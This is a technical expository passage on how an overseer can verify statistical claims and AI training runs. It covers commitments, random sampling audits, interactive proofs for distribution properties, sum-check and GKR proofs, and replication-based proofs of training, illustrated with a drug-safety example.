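In *Uncheatable Grid Computing and Its Application in Drug Discovery*, Murugesan and Du used this method to let a supervisor check whether other people's computers had done all the work of scoring how well candidate drug molecules fit a protein. With 10 billion scores and a sample of 1,000, the supervisor repeated about one calculation in ten million and received 0.53 megabytes of data, compared with 20 gigabytes for naive sampling.

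A developer could commit to a training corpus in the same way, as *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes. An overseer could then open random training documents and know that they belonged to the committed corpus. But the proposal covers only the integrity of the records. It doesn't prove that the training was done correctly or show what the model learned from the records.

A health record with a few coded fields has few possible values, so anyone who sees its hash could try them all until one matched. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, prevent this by mixing a secret random string, called a salt, into each hash. The prover reveals the salt only for records it has to open.

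An overseer working alone can choose positions by rolling dice. When other people need to trust the draw, no single party should control it. In a 2011 audit in Merced County, California, four people each contributed two digits to the starting number of a random number generator, and anyone could check which ballots it selected. Karamuk and colleagues use a public network that publishes a new random value every three seconds. Independent servers record when the commitment arrives, and a value published a few seconds later determines the sample.

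A dishonest prover could still make several attempts and show only the most favorable sample, because reordering the records or changing the salts gives a new commitment and therefore a new sample. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that if ten of 1,000 records are bad and the prover has to open 100, it escapes detection 35% of the time with one attempt and 88% of the time if it secretly makes five and shows the best. They propose agreeing on a name for the audit in advance and having the servers accept only one commitment under it. A record that the prover refuses to open counts as a failure.

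### How many bad records would a sample catch?

If a fraction f of the committed records are bad, one random draw misses them with probability 1 − f. All of n independent draws miss them with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance of drawing at least one bad record is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Random sampling works very well against widespread corruption. In *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues use it to let a customer check whether a storage company still has a file. If the company has corrupted 1% of the file's 10,000 blocks, checking 460 random blocks will expose the corruption more than 99% of the time. Roughly the same number would be enough for a file with 200 million blocks if 1% were corrupted.

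Suppose that someone has fabricated the 32 extra liver injuries. They make up 0.000016% of the database, so an overseer would have to draw about 19 million records to have a 95% chance of including even one. At a minute per record, checking them would take more than 150 working years.

In an election audit, 32 would be the margin, which Ek, Blom and colleagues (2025) define in *Doing More With Less* as the smallest number of vote records that must be wrong for the reported outcome to be wrong. The margin can be smaller than the winner's lead. In one of their examples, voters rank four candidates on 60 ballots and the winner leads by four votes in the final round, but changing a single record changes who is eliminated first, and with it the winner. Fewer than 32 false records could also undermine the drug warning. If 21 of the injuries were false, the true count would be 51, and chance alone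 would produce a count at least that high about one time in twenty. To rule out 21 false records, an overseer would need about 28.5 million draws.

Uniform sampling is an inefficient way to find false injuries, though. They affect the warning only if the prover counts them, so the overseer can demand the positions of all 72 injured carriers. If 32 of those records are false, opening five at random will reveal a false one 95% of the time, and opening all 72 takes little more than an hour. Hidden injuries are harder to find. If the prover deleted the gene variant from 32 injured carriers' files before committing, the overseer would have to search the whole database for those files.

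Ateniese and colleagues found a way to protect stored files against such small changes. The customer first encodes the file with an error-correcting code, which adds redundant blocks so that the original can be rebuilt if a few blocks are lost. A storage company then has to corrupt many blocks to do any damage, and a modest sample will catch that. This works because the customer starts with the correct file. A prover that assembles its own dataset would encode the false records along with the real ones, so the method would help only if someone trustworthy, such as the hospitals, encoded the records first.

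The formula gives the chance of drawing a bad record, but the reader still has to recognise it. A fabricated file can describe an ordinary patient with an ordinary liver injury. If readers have a one in ten chance of spotting each fake, independently of the others, opening all 72 files still leaves about a 3% chance of missing all 32 fakes. If the fakes are indistinguishable from real files, reading more files does not help, and the overseer has to check with the hospital or the patient.

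A commitment preserves records whether or not they are true. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) builds cryptographic audits of AI training on commitments to the data, and acknowledges that these audits don't protect against someone who manipulates the data itself. Opening committed records also can't reveal that the prover left some patients out before building the tree, or that the patients in it differ from those who will take the drug. Lindeman and Stark say that an election audit might be "mere theater" without convincing evidence that nobody has altered, added or lost ballots.

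## Can an untrusted prover reduce the data an overseer needs?

When an overseer audits random records, the prover only has to reveal those records. But the prover claims to know the whole dataset, and the overseer may be able to use that knowledge without trusting the prover.

Suppose a model outputs a description of how 40 yes-or-no facts about people's genes, drugs and illnesses combine across a population. The facts allow about 10¹² different profiles. According to this description, the entropy of the profiles is 30 bits, so the population is about as varied as if a billion profiles were equally common. The overseer could learn little about the entropy from a sample of 10,000 people, because they could easily all have different profiles whether it was 30 bits or 35.

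In 2018, Alessandro Chiesa and Tom Gur introduced interactive proofs for claims of this kind. Chiesa and Gur treat the data as a distribution that assigns a probability to each of N possible values (here, the profiles). The prover knows the distribution and claims it has some property. The verifier can draw random values from the distribution and exchange messages with the prover. These proofs are complete and sound in the usual sense, except that the verifier has to reject a false claim only if the distribution is far from having the property. The main quantity to keep low is the sample complexity, the number of values the verifier has to draw.

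"Far" refers to total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of values. With a tolerance of 0.1, a group of profiles could make up 30% of the population when the claim implies 20%. This tolerance is much too coarse for the drug warning, and an ordinary random sample is enough to estimate a common rate. Interactive proofs are more useful for statistics that depend on the whole distribution, such as entropy or support size (the number of different values that occur).

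### Sending the whole distribution

*Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proofs for Distribution Properties* (Herman and Rothblum, 2023) describes a simple one-message protocol from Chiesa and Gur's work. The prover sends the probability of every value. The verifier works out from this list whether the property holds, which takes no data, and then draws a sample to test whether the list describes the real distribution.

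If the list gives all 10¹² profiles the same probability, the verifier can test it by counting repeats. A sample of s people should contain about s²/2N pairs with the same profile, where N is the number of profiles, so 100 million people should give about 5,000 pairs. Any distribution at a distance of ε from uniform should give at least 1 + 4ε² times as many, or at least 5,200 pairs at a distance of 0.1. The count typically varies by about 71 pairs by chance, so the verifier can usually tell such a distribution from a uniform one. If the list gives unequal probabilities, the verifier can split the more common profiles into several equally likely parts and run the same kind of test. In general, the sample size must be on the order of √N/ε².

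The verifier's main burden is the size of the message. At eight bytes per probability, the list would fill eight terabytes, and the verifier would have to process all of it.

### Hiding real draws among random ones

Entropy and support size are label-invariant, which means that they stay the same if someone renames the values. They depend only on how many values have each probability, so the verifier can do without the full list. Herman and Rothblum (2022), in *Verifying The Unseen*, used this to cut the communication to order √N, up to logarithmic factors. Their honest prover needed an impractical amount of computation, however. In 2023 they published a version in which the prover's work grows roughly in proportion to N:

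1. The verifier flips a coin for each entry in a list. On heads it draws a value from the real distribution, and on tails it picks one of the N possible values at random. It sends the list to the prover and keeps the coin flips secret.
2. The prover tags each value with its probability, or says that the value never occurs.
3. The verifier checks how many values have each probability. If 20% of the real draws carry the tag "one in a billion", there should be 200 million such values. That is 0.02% of 10¹², so about 0.02% of the random picks should carry the same tag.
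4. The verifier draws a new sample and counts how often the real values from the first list turn up again. Those with the tag "one in a billion" should return at that rate.

The verifier measures the commonest values directly, since they turn up often enough in its own sample.

The verifier needs both tests because wrong tags can pass step 4 and still fail step 3. Suppose a dishonest prover puts the tag p on a mixture of real draws, half with a true probability of 0.5p and half with 1.5p. The average is p, so the values return at the right rate and pass step 4. But the number of values that a group of draws stands for depends on the average of 1/probability, which is 1.33/p for this mixture. A third more random picks than expected will therefore carry the tag, and the prover will fail step 3. It can't avoid this by tagging the random picks differently, because it doesn't know which ones they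 are. If the two tests could be exact, only correct tags would pass both.

### What the saving amounts to

Without a prover, estimating entropy, support size or the distance from uniform takes order N/log N samples. For N = 10¹², that is about 36 billion, ignoring constants. With a prover, it takes order √N samples, or a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

These figures also leave out the error tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.1, the factor of 1/ε² in the full-list protocol turns a million samples into 100 million. The 2023 protocol's sample size grows with a much higher power of 1/ε. In their proof, Herman and Rothblum multiply 50√N × log N/(σ²τ²), where σ is the tolerance and τ is σ²/500, by another factor that grows with log N and 1/τ. Even if that last factor is 1, a tolerance of 0.1 requires more than 3 × 10²⁰ samples at N = 10¹². A verifier could learn the entire distribution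 without a prover from order N/σ² samples, or 10¹⁴. A tighter analysis might greatly reduce the number of samples the protocol needs, but the current proof does not guarantee any saving at this N.

### Why some claims need √N samples

For some claims about how common each of N profiles is, Chiesa and Gur showed that every protocol needs at least order √N samples. One such claim is that all N profiles are equally common. If this is true, an honest prover knows nothing about the distribution that the verifier doesn't, because the claim describes it completely. The verifier can therefore work out what an honest prover would say and run the protocol alone. A true claim still passes, and a claim that is far from true still fails because soundness holds against every prover, including one the verifier simulates. Any protocol for verifying uniformity therefore also works as a test without a prover,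 so it needs at least as many samples as the best such test.

That test depends on repeated profiles. For example, one population might have all 10¹² profiles equally common, while another has a random half of them equally common and none of the rest. A sample of 100,000 people contains a repeated profile about 0.5% of the time in the first population and 1% of the time in the second. The verifier therefore nearly always sees 100,000 different profiles and can't tell which population they came from. The two populations differ by one bit of entropy and by a factor of two in support size, so the same limit applies to verifying entropy and support size.

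Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Statistical Properties*, point out that adding provers who know the same distribution does not help, since the verifier can imagine them all. This doesn't rule out debate, because an honest critic of a false claim knows something the verifier cannot imagine. In the second population, the critic could name the half of the profiles that never occur. If the claim were true, about half of the people drawn would have one of those profiles, and the chance that none of ten people would is about one in a thousand. Ten draws would therefore refute the claim, as long as the critic had committed to that half before the draws, for example with a hash tree.

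### More properties and stronger queries

Many interesting properties are not label-invariant. For example, an overseer might want to know whether only five of the 40 facts affect how common a profile is, which depends on what each profile contains. *Interactive Proofs for General Distribution Properties* (Herman and Rothblum, 2024) extended interactive proofs to a broad class of such properties. The number of samples needed is of order N^(18/19), which for N = 10¹² is more than 200 billion even before allowing for the tolerance.

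A year later, *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (Herman and Rothblum, 2025) introduced a much more efficient method that relies on cryptography. The prover uses a hash tree to commit to a complete distribution. The verifier can then ask for the probability of any value, or the total probability of all values up to a given point, and know that every answer comes from the same distribution. The verifier uses its own sample to test whether the committed distribution is close to the real one. The protocol takes four messages and on the order of √N/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors. It works for any property that a computer could check efficiently from a full description of the distribution.

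In exchange, the soundness guarantee is weaker because it covers only provers with limited computing power and assumes they cannot find two inputs with the same hash. The honest prover also has to do a lot of work, although the amount is polynomial in N.

If the data are a stored database, the number of different records can replace N, with modest overhead. For 200 million records and a tolerance of 0.1, the verifier would need about 1.4 million draws, ignoring logarithmic factors. Reading that many records at a minute each would take one person about 12 working years, so this is realistic only if a program can read them.

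Verifying entropy still takes many samples with this method, because a small error in the distribution can cause an error in the entropy about log N times as large. At N = 10¹², verifying an entropy to within one bit requires a tolerance of about 1/40 in the distribution, and on the order of 1.6 billion samples. Verifying it to within 0.1 bits takes on the order of 160 billion, which is no better than the 36 billion given above for working without a prover.

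Biswas, Bun and colleagues, in *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles*, reduce the verifier's queries and samples below order √N by giving it a stronger kind of access. The verifier can name two profiles and ask for a random person who has one or the other. A few such queries show which profile is more common and by roughly how much. With a prover's help, the number of queries and samples grows only as a power of log N. Without a prover, testing some label-invariant properties takes on the order of N^(1/3) queries, or 10,000 for N = 10¹². The amount of communication between prover and verifier still grows as √N.

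The prover is necessary because comparisons alone can miss a simple lie. Suppose that 1,000 profiles are equally common and no others occur, but the prover claims that there are a million. Any two profiles in the verifier's sample will be equally common, as the prover said. To catch the lie, the verifier can ask the prover for a list of the million profiles, pick a few at random, and compare each with a profile it has already seen in the data. Nearly all of the profiles it picks will never occur in the data.

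The verifier also needs someone who will answer these queries honestly. A hospital network could search its records for people with either of two profiles. But an overseer who trusts the network to do that honestly could often ask it to calculate the statistic instead.

### Proving that the data contain a pattern

Few provers want to convince anyone that their data are uniform. A model with something useful to say usually claims the opposite, that the data contain a pattern. Canonne and colleagues found that a verifier can check whether a distribution is far from uniform with a constant number of samples, however large N is. One round of their basic protocol goes as follows:

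1. The verifier flips a coin in secret. On heads it draws the profile of a real person. On tails it makes up a profile by choosing each of the 40 facts at random.
2. The verifier sends the profile to the prover.
3. The prover guesses whether the profile is real.
4. The verifier accepts if the guess is right.

An honest prover says "real" whenever the profile is more common among real people than among made-up ones. This guess is right with probability (1 + ε)/2 if the real distribution is at distance ε from uniform. If the real distribution is uniform, real and made-up profiles have the same distribution, so no prover can be right more than half the time.

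At a distance of 0.1, the honest prover is right 55% of the time. A verifier who plays 2,000 rounds and requires at least 1,050 right answers will err in either direction about 1% of the time. This takes about 1,000 real people, whereas counting repeats takes 100 million. The argument for the √N limit doesn't apply because the verifier doesn't know the pattern and so cannot guess as the honest prover would.

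The same idea works for checking whether two kinds of facts are related. The verifier makes fake profiles by combining one real person's genes with another's medical history. If genes and medical history are unrelated, the fake profiles look exactly like real ones, so if a prover can reliably pick out the real ones, the two must be related.

This makes the method unusually promising for learned statistics. The theorem assumes that the prover knows the whole distribution, but a model with only partial knowledge can still take the test. If it guesses right clearly more than half the time, it has shown that a relationship exists, without producing any data or explaining how it learned of the relationship. But the verifier should use people whose records the model has never seen, because a model that has memorised its training records could recognise the real profiles, and its success would then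 be weak evidence about patients in general.

The method works badly for weak patterns. Suppose half of the people taking drug A carry gene variant M, and the liver injury rates are 0.18% for carriers and 0.10% for everyone else. The distance from no relationship is only 0.0004, so a perfect prover that sees whether each person has M and a liver injury would be right 50.02% of the time. Confirming this would take tens of millions of rounds, so counting the injuries would be easier. If the prover saw a larger profile, a good score would also not show which pattern it had used. It might have used a link between a gene and asthma that has nothing to do with the drug.

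### Protecting both sides' data

In the tagging protocol, the prover reveals how common every value in the list is, which a company that sells its data may not want to do. Canonne and colleagues therefore provide a zero-knowledge version of the guessing game, in which the verifier learns almost nothing beyond what its own samples show and the fact that the claim is true. The verifier combines several samples into each question, so that real and made-up questions differ much more and an honest prover is almost always right. Since the verifier already knows the answer to its own question, it learns nothing new from a correct reply. This guarantee holds only if the verifier follows the protocol, because a dishonest one might learn more by choosing its questions differently.

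The verifier may also need to protect private data, because its questions can contain real patients' profiles. Du, Tankala and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties*, study differentially private protocols, in which adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any conversation by only a small factor.

Strong privacy can remove the benefit of keeping the verifier's coin flips secret. If a message hardly depends on which people the verifier drew, a prover who knows the distribution could have produced a similar message alone. For one-round protocols with s samples, Du and colleagues prove that the benefit disappears when the privacy parameter, which limits how much one record can affect the message, is of order 1/√s or less. For a million samples, that is about 0.001. Without secret coins, the best known protocol for label-invariant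 properties needs on the order of N^(2/3) samples. For N = 10¹², that is about 100 million samples, compared with about a million with secret coins. Secret coins do help when the privacy requirement is very loose. Du and colleagues have withdrawn an earlier claim about private versions of cryptographic arguments because of an error.

### Checking a learned rule

A prover might also offer a rule for predicting, say, which patients will have a liver injury. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) introduced PAC verification for such rules. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the name of a standard theory of learning from examples. The prover claims that its rule's error rate is within ε of the lowest of any rule in a certain class. The verifier has to check this with fewer labelled examples than it would need to learn a good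 rule itself.

A few hundred new patients are enough for a fair estimate of the rule's error rate. If the verifier knows that some rule in the class makes no mistakes, it only has to make this estimate, which can take far less data than learning a rule. Usually it doesn't know that, so it may find that the rule is wrong 15% of the time without being able to tell whether 15% is excellent or poor. A proof that the prover ran the agreed training program wouldn't settle this, because the training data could be skewed or the program could have produced a bad rule.

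The prover therefore has to show that no other rule in the class would do much better. Goldwasser and colleagues found a class, called multi-thresholds, for which an overseer can check this with little data. In a medical version, a rule would set a cutoff dose for each of d gene variants and predict an injury above it.

For a single variant, the prover can name a dose such that 5% of patients were injured at lower doses and 5% took that dose or more without injury. Any cutoff at or above the named dose misses the injured 5%, and any lower cutoff gives a false alarm for the uninjured 5%, so every cutoff has an error rate of at least 5%. A cutoff at the named dose has an error rate of 10%, so the prover has shown the best possible rate to within a factor of two. With d variants, the prover names a dose for each, and the verifier tests the stated percentages together. This takes roughly √d examples,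 while learning the cutoffs to the same standard takes roughly d. For 10,000 variants, testing takes on the order of 100 examples instead of 10,000, leaving out the tolerance and logarithmic factors.

The number d is the VC dimension of this class, the largest number of examples that its rules can label in every possible way. It measures how flexible the class is. Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed a class for which checking takes as many examples as learning, up to a logarithmic factor. In that class, a small sample looks almost the same whether it comes from all possible inputs or only from a region that matches one hidden rule.

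Saachi Mutreja and Jonathan Shafer proved in 2023 that PAC verification takes at least order √d examples for classes of VC dimension d, so the multi-threshold protocol cannot be improved much. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, derive a related lower bound, again from the absence of repeated inputs. If there are m possible inputs, a verifier with far fewer than √m samples will probably see no input twice. It then can't tell whether the data cover all m inputs or only about half of them, chosen so that some rule in the class fits.

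They also show that an overseer can sometimes manage without a prover. If it is comparing real patients with a claimed distribution and cares only about differences that some simple class of rules could detect, on the order of d/ε² samples are enough, however large N is. Here d is the VC dimension of the class and ε is the tolerance. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is about 10,000 patients. More complicated differences may go unnoticed.

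Rare outcomes are a problem for PAC verification too. If one patient in a thousand has a liver injury, a rule that always predicts "no injury" is wrong only 0.1% of the time. It would easily pass with a tolerance of 10%, although it is useless to a doctor.

### Where the honest draws come from

All of these results assume that the verifier's own samples are truly drawn from the right distribution. If the prover supplies the samples, it can invent a population in which its claims are true, draw from that population, and answer every question consistently. If the samples come from committed records, the proof applies only to those records, including any that are forged.

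To check a claim about patients, the overseer needs a source of patient data that the prover doesn't control. Canonne and colleagues consider it unrealistic for a dataset's buyer to already have on the order of √N samples from it. If the seller provided them, it would disclose large parts of the data to one customer after another. An overseer could plausibly get 1,000 patients' records from independent hospitals, but not 100 million.

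If the hospitals' patients are older or sicker than the people the advice will affect, a prover who knows those hospitals could honestly prove that a pattern exists there when it doesn't exist in the wider population. A prover who knows only the wider population might guess badly and fail to get a true claim accepted.

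## Can a proof show that the statistic was computed correctly?

Suppose the hospital network has committed to its file of 200 million records, and the overseer wants to check only that 72 is the right count for that file. Debate could settle this if a second model had access to the file and named an error. Verifiable computation, a branch of cryptography and complexity theory, needs no second model. The prover sends a proof with its answer, and the overseer checks the proof. A false answer has almost no chance of passing.

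*State of the Art Report* (Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues, 2022) points out that the check covers only whether an agreed program was executed correctly. If that program counts patients twice when they change hospitals, a valid proof will confirm the inflated total.

### Adding up eight numbers

Many of these proofs rely on the sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1992. Suppose eight hospitals treated the 72 injured carriers, and each hospital has a three-digit binary address x₁x₂x₃:

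| Address | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injured carriers | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 12 | 14 |

The protocol needs a formula g(x₁, x₂, x₃) that equals the table's entry at each address and is also defined at other points. When two variables are fixed, g follows a straight line in the third. For example, the entries at 000 and 100 are 5 and 9, so g rises by 4 for each step in x₁, and g(3, 0, 0) is 5 + 3 × 4 = 17. All the arithmetic is modulo a prime, here 101, so only the remainder after division by 101 counts.

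1. The prover adds up the entries with x₁ = 0, which gives 26, and those with x₁ = 1, which gives 46. It sends the line 26 + 20x. The verifier checks that 26 + 46 = 72, picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 3, and finds that the line's value there is 86.
2. The prover now has to show that the four values of g with x₁ = 3 add up to 86. They are 17, 21, 22 and 26, so it sends the line 38 + 10x. The verifier checks that 38 + 48 = 86, picks 4, and gets 78.
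3. Two values remain, g(3, 4, 0) = 37 and g(3, 4, 1) = 41. The prover sends 37 + 4x. The verifier checks that 37 + 41 = 78, picks 2, and gets 45.
4. The verifier finds g(3, 4, 2) from the table and accepts if it is 45.

Suppose the prover wants the drug to look safe and claims that the total is 40. The correct line, 26 + 20x, would expose the lie, so the prover has to send a different line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 40, such as 14 + 12x. Two different lines meet at no more than one of the 101 possible points, and these two meet at x = 49. If the verifier picks 3, the prover has to defend a total of 50 in the next round when the true one is 86. In each later round, the chance that the verifier picks a point where the false line meets the correct one is again at most one in 101. If that never happens, the prover's last number will not match g.

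Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues (2026) recall in *Sum-Check Protocol for Approximate Computations* that the soundness error is in general at most vd/|S|. Here v is the number of variables, d is the highest power of any one variable, and |S| is the number of values from which the verifier picks. For the eight hospitals, the bound is 3/101, or about 3%.

The drug count needs three columns of ones and zeros, marking whether each patient carries M, took drug A and had a liver injury. The product of a patient's three marks is 1 only for an injured carrier who took the drug, so the sum of the products is the count. Addresses of 28 bits are enough for 200 million records. Since the product of three lines is a cubic, the prover sends four numbers in each of 28 rounds. With a 128-bit prime, the messages total about 1.8 kilobytes, and the soundness error is below one in 10³⁶. Doubling the number of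 records adds one round. The verifier also needs a similar check that every mark is 0 or 1, because changing a 1 to 15 in a counted patient's record would add 14 to the count.

The last step takes the most work because g(3, 4, 2) depends on all eight entries. A verifier that computes it alone has to read the entire table, and could have just added up the entries itself. *Spain* (DeStefano, Golub and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy, a polynomial commitment. This is a short string that binds the prover to the whole formula g in advance and lets it prove the value of g at any point the verifier names. Those points include the table entries, which are all a hash tree can open. For example, the entry at address 101 is g(1, 0, 1). The network could therefore use a single commitment for both the count and random audits, but soundness now depends on the prover being unable to break the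 commitment.

### From a sum to a whole computation

Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum extended sum-check to whole computations in 2008, in what people now call the GKR protocol. It treats a computation as a circuit, with layers of gates that each add or multiply two values from the layer before. The verifier starts from the claimed output and works backwards:

1. Each layer's gate values form a table, which the protocol extends to a formula like g.
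2. Any value of that formula equals a sum over pairs of gates in the preceding layer. Each pair contributes its sum or product, multiplied by a wiring term that is 1 if the pair feeds the gate in question and 0 if it does not.
3. The parties run sum-check on this sum. It leaves the verifier with two claims about the preceding layer, which a random combination merges into one.
4. They repeat this until the only remaining claim is about the input data, where the verifier can use the commitment.

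The verifier never recomputes a layer. In *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) show how much work each side does for a circuit with S gates, L layers and n inputs, if its wiring is regular enough for a small program to describe. The prover's work is polynomial in S. The verifier's work is n times a polynomial in L and log S. The factor of n comes from reading the inputs, which the verifier can avoid by using a polynomial commitment. Correlations suit this protocol well because they consist mostly of sums of products, and a circuit can add up 200 million numbers in 28 layers. Fitting a regression through thousands of successive adjustments takes a much deeper circuit, which means more work for the verifier.

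The prover and verifier don't have to be online at the same time. In the Fiat–Shamir transformation, a hash of the prover's messages so far replaces each of the verifier's random choices, so the proof becomes a file that anyone can check later. But a dishonest prover can try different messages until the hash produces a number that helps it cheat. With the prime 101, this would take about a hundred tries per round, so real systems use numbers so large that no feasible search would succeed. Cryptographers call such a proof succinct if it is much shorter and quicker to check than the computation itself.

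### When the records are private

In the eight-hospital example, the prover's first message disclosed that one group of hospitals had 26 injured carriers and the other had 46. A zero-knowledge proof would show that the total is 72 and reveal nothing else. The prover can build one by hiding the numbers in commitments and then proving that a verifier who could see them would have accepted.

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that ZKAudit, the system from *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, uses such proofs in two stages. A model's developer first commits to the training data and the weights. Auditors can later ask for any function of them and receive the result with a proof. A hospital network could answer questions about its records in the same way, and the overseer would learn the figures 40,000 and 72 without seeing the records.

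Even with zero-knowledge proofs, the answers can reveal private information. Someone who asks for the number of injured carriers in a town, and then for the number excluding one street, may learn about a single patient. The network would have to limit the questions it answers.

An overseer who could run the count personally would want checking the proof to take less work than counting. DeStefano and colleagues note that this requirement no longer applies if privacy law keeps the overseer from seeing the records.

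### Proving approximate arithmetic

Whole numbers fit easily into arithmetic modulo a prime, but entropies, regression coefficients and model training need fractions. Computers usually store these as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and round after every operation. If a computer kept three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right would give 1,000, because the computer would round 1,004 down each time. Adding the two fours first would give 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums among thousands of small units, and programmers usually cannot control the order of addition. Bitan and colleagues point out that a program can therefore give different results in two runs on the same machine, so the verifier has no single right answer to check against.

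Rounding also takes a lot of computation to prove. Numbers modulo a prime have no order, so even to compare two 32-bit numbers, the prover must break their difference into bits and satisfy 33 equations. According to DeStefano and colleagues, proving a computation typically takes 100,000 to a million times as much work as running it.

Their system, Spain, accepts equations that hold to within a small error, so a division or a square root takes only one equation. They tested it on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with an input of 32 tokens (words or parts of words). Spain needed 42 million equations where an older encoding needed 22.6 billion, and it produced the proof in 750 seconds instead of an estimated 45 hours. Proving still took about 11,000 times as long as running the model. Checking the proof took 78 seconds, while the verifier's own machine could have run the model in less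 than half a second. On the largest linear programming problem they tested, checking was faster than solving, at 30 milliseconds compared with 300. Spain does not yet offer zero knowledge.

Spain tolerates errors in the computation, but its proof messages are still exact. Bitan and colleagues let both parties compute approximately. In their version of sum-check, the verifier accepts each step if the two sides agree to within a tolerance δ. Modulo a prime, a dishonest prover goes undetected only if the verifier picks the exact point where the false line meets the true one. With ordinary fractions, the two lines are also close together near that point, so the prover can shrink its error a little in every round. The researchers prove that the prover is unlikely to shrink an initial error Δ to an acceptable size if Δ is large enough compared with δ. For a fixed degree d, the number of extra digits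 needed grows with the logarithm of the table's size.

Das and colleagues have extended the result to GKR, and so to whole circuits. An honest prover always passes if its answer is within some Δ₀ of the exact one, and any prover probably fails if its answer is off by more than a larger amount Δ. Answers in between may pass or fail. The extra precision needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, which again favours shallow computations such as correlations. Given the gate values, the honest prover needs on the order of S log S operations to produce its messages. The protocol also has a zero-knowledge version. These are theorems, but nobody has yet measured the resources the protocol needs on a real dataset.

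### Proving how a model was trained

If the warning is a learned statistic, the overseer has no count to check. But training is also a computation over stored data, so a developer could commit to the corpus and prove that the declared training program produced the model's weights from it. Such a proof would rule out secret additions to the data, but it would not show that the corpus links M to liver injury or that the warning comes from such a link.

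The most direct method is to prove every training step, including the model's predictions, the calculation of its errors and the update of its weights. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compare the resources that four such systems need: zkPoT, Confidential-DPproof, ZKAudit and Kaizen.

| System | Weights in the model | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
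| zkPoT | 1,000 | 10 minutes, plus an hour to commit | 30 s | 350 MB |
| Confidential-DPproof | 41,000 | 100 hours | 100 hours | none (interactive) |
| ZKAudit | 3.5 million | 328 s per step | 0.006 s | 9 kB |
| Kaizen | 10.1 million | 882 s per step | 0.13 s | 1.6 MB |

In the last two, the verifier does little work, but the prover does an enormous amount. A recent language model with 1.6 billion weights took 80,957 training steps. At Kaizen's speed, proving that many steps would take more than two years even for a network 160 times smaller. Other designs are faster. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) cites a system called zkDL that proves a training step in under a second for an eight-layer network with 10 million weights and 64 examples per step.

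Proofs are more practical for fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts a finished model, because the developer can restrict the changes to a small set of weights. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), each step took about 17 seconds to prove in the less demanding of two settings. Ten thousand steps would take about two days at that rate. A laptop could check the final 4.1-megabyte proof in 0.18 seconds.

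In Liang and colleagues' method, the developer commits to the model's weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how well the committed model predicts them. The developer doesn't have to prove how the model was trained. The researchers estimate that the proof takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens, plus about half an hour for the commitment, which later audits can reuse. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. The researchers added up timings of separate operations, so a complete run might take longer.

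An overseer could use this method to test the learned warning on new patients. At 131 seconds per patient history, 40,000 histories would take about two months. The overseer would also have to send the histories to the developer, so the method protects the model's weights and training data but not the new patients' histories.

### Checking a training run by repeating parts of it

Schemes that need less computation replace the proof with a transcript, a series of copies of the model saved at different points in training. In proof-of-learning, the verifier repeats the stretches of training where the weights changed most. In proof-of-training-data, the verifier checks each saved copy for signs that it had memorised the data it had just trained on. Some early transcripts could be forged, and Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, describe both schemes as efficient but without rigorous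 guarantees, citing practical attacks.

Part of the problem was that floating-point arithmetic gives slightly different weights when someone honestly repeats the training on a different machine, so a small discrepancy doesn't prove that anyone cheated. Arun and colleagues fixed this with RepOps, a software library that performs operations in the same order on every machine, so that honest runs produce identical weights. Training a model with about a billion weights this way took roughly 60% longer on one type of GPU.

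With exact agreement, a verifier can hire two trainers to run the same program and needs only one of them to be honest. If their results differ, a referee with little computing power finds the culprit:

1. Each trainer sends hashes of its saved copies from, say, 20 points in the run. The referee finds the first interval in which they diverge.
2. The trainers repeat that interval and save copies at closer points. For a run of 80,957 steps, four rounds are enough to isolate the first step on which they disagree.
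3. The trainers send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step, and the referee finds the first operation where the inputs match but the outputs differ.
4. The referee performs that operation and rejects the trainer who got it wrong.

This is essentially the debate over the ledger, but about a matrix multiplication instead of a patient's record. If 20 copies are saved per round, a dispute requires repeating less than 6% of the training. Arun and colleagues put the total overhead below a factor of ten, compared with at least 10,000 for cryptographic proofs. But the referee may accept a false result if both trainers are dishonest, and if they collude, there will be no disagreement for it to resolve. Woodcock and colleagues warn that replication relies on failures being independent, while cloud providers tend to use the same hardware and software everywhere. Both trainers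 also need the full dataset, which a hospital network may be unable to share.

*TAO* (2025) allows floating-point differences between machines that run the computation correctly, which avoids the slowdown from a fixed order of operations. It sets a separate error threshold for each kind of operation, based on how much correct runs normally differ, so it can't detect a deviation small enough to pass as ordinary rounding.

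Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) used RepOps for an entire pre-training run in *OPEN-1B*. Their model has 1.6 billion weights and learned from 400 billion tokens of public text and code over 80,957 steps. Training took 28 days on 48 GPUs, about five times slower than with ordinary optimised software. The developers published a hash for every step, and anyone can repeat a step on a single computer and compare the result with the published hash.

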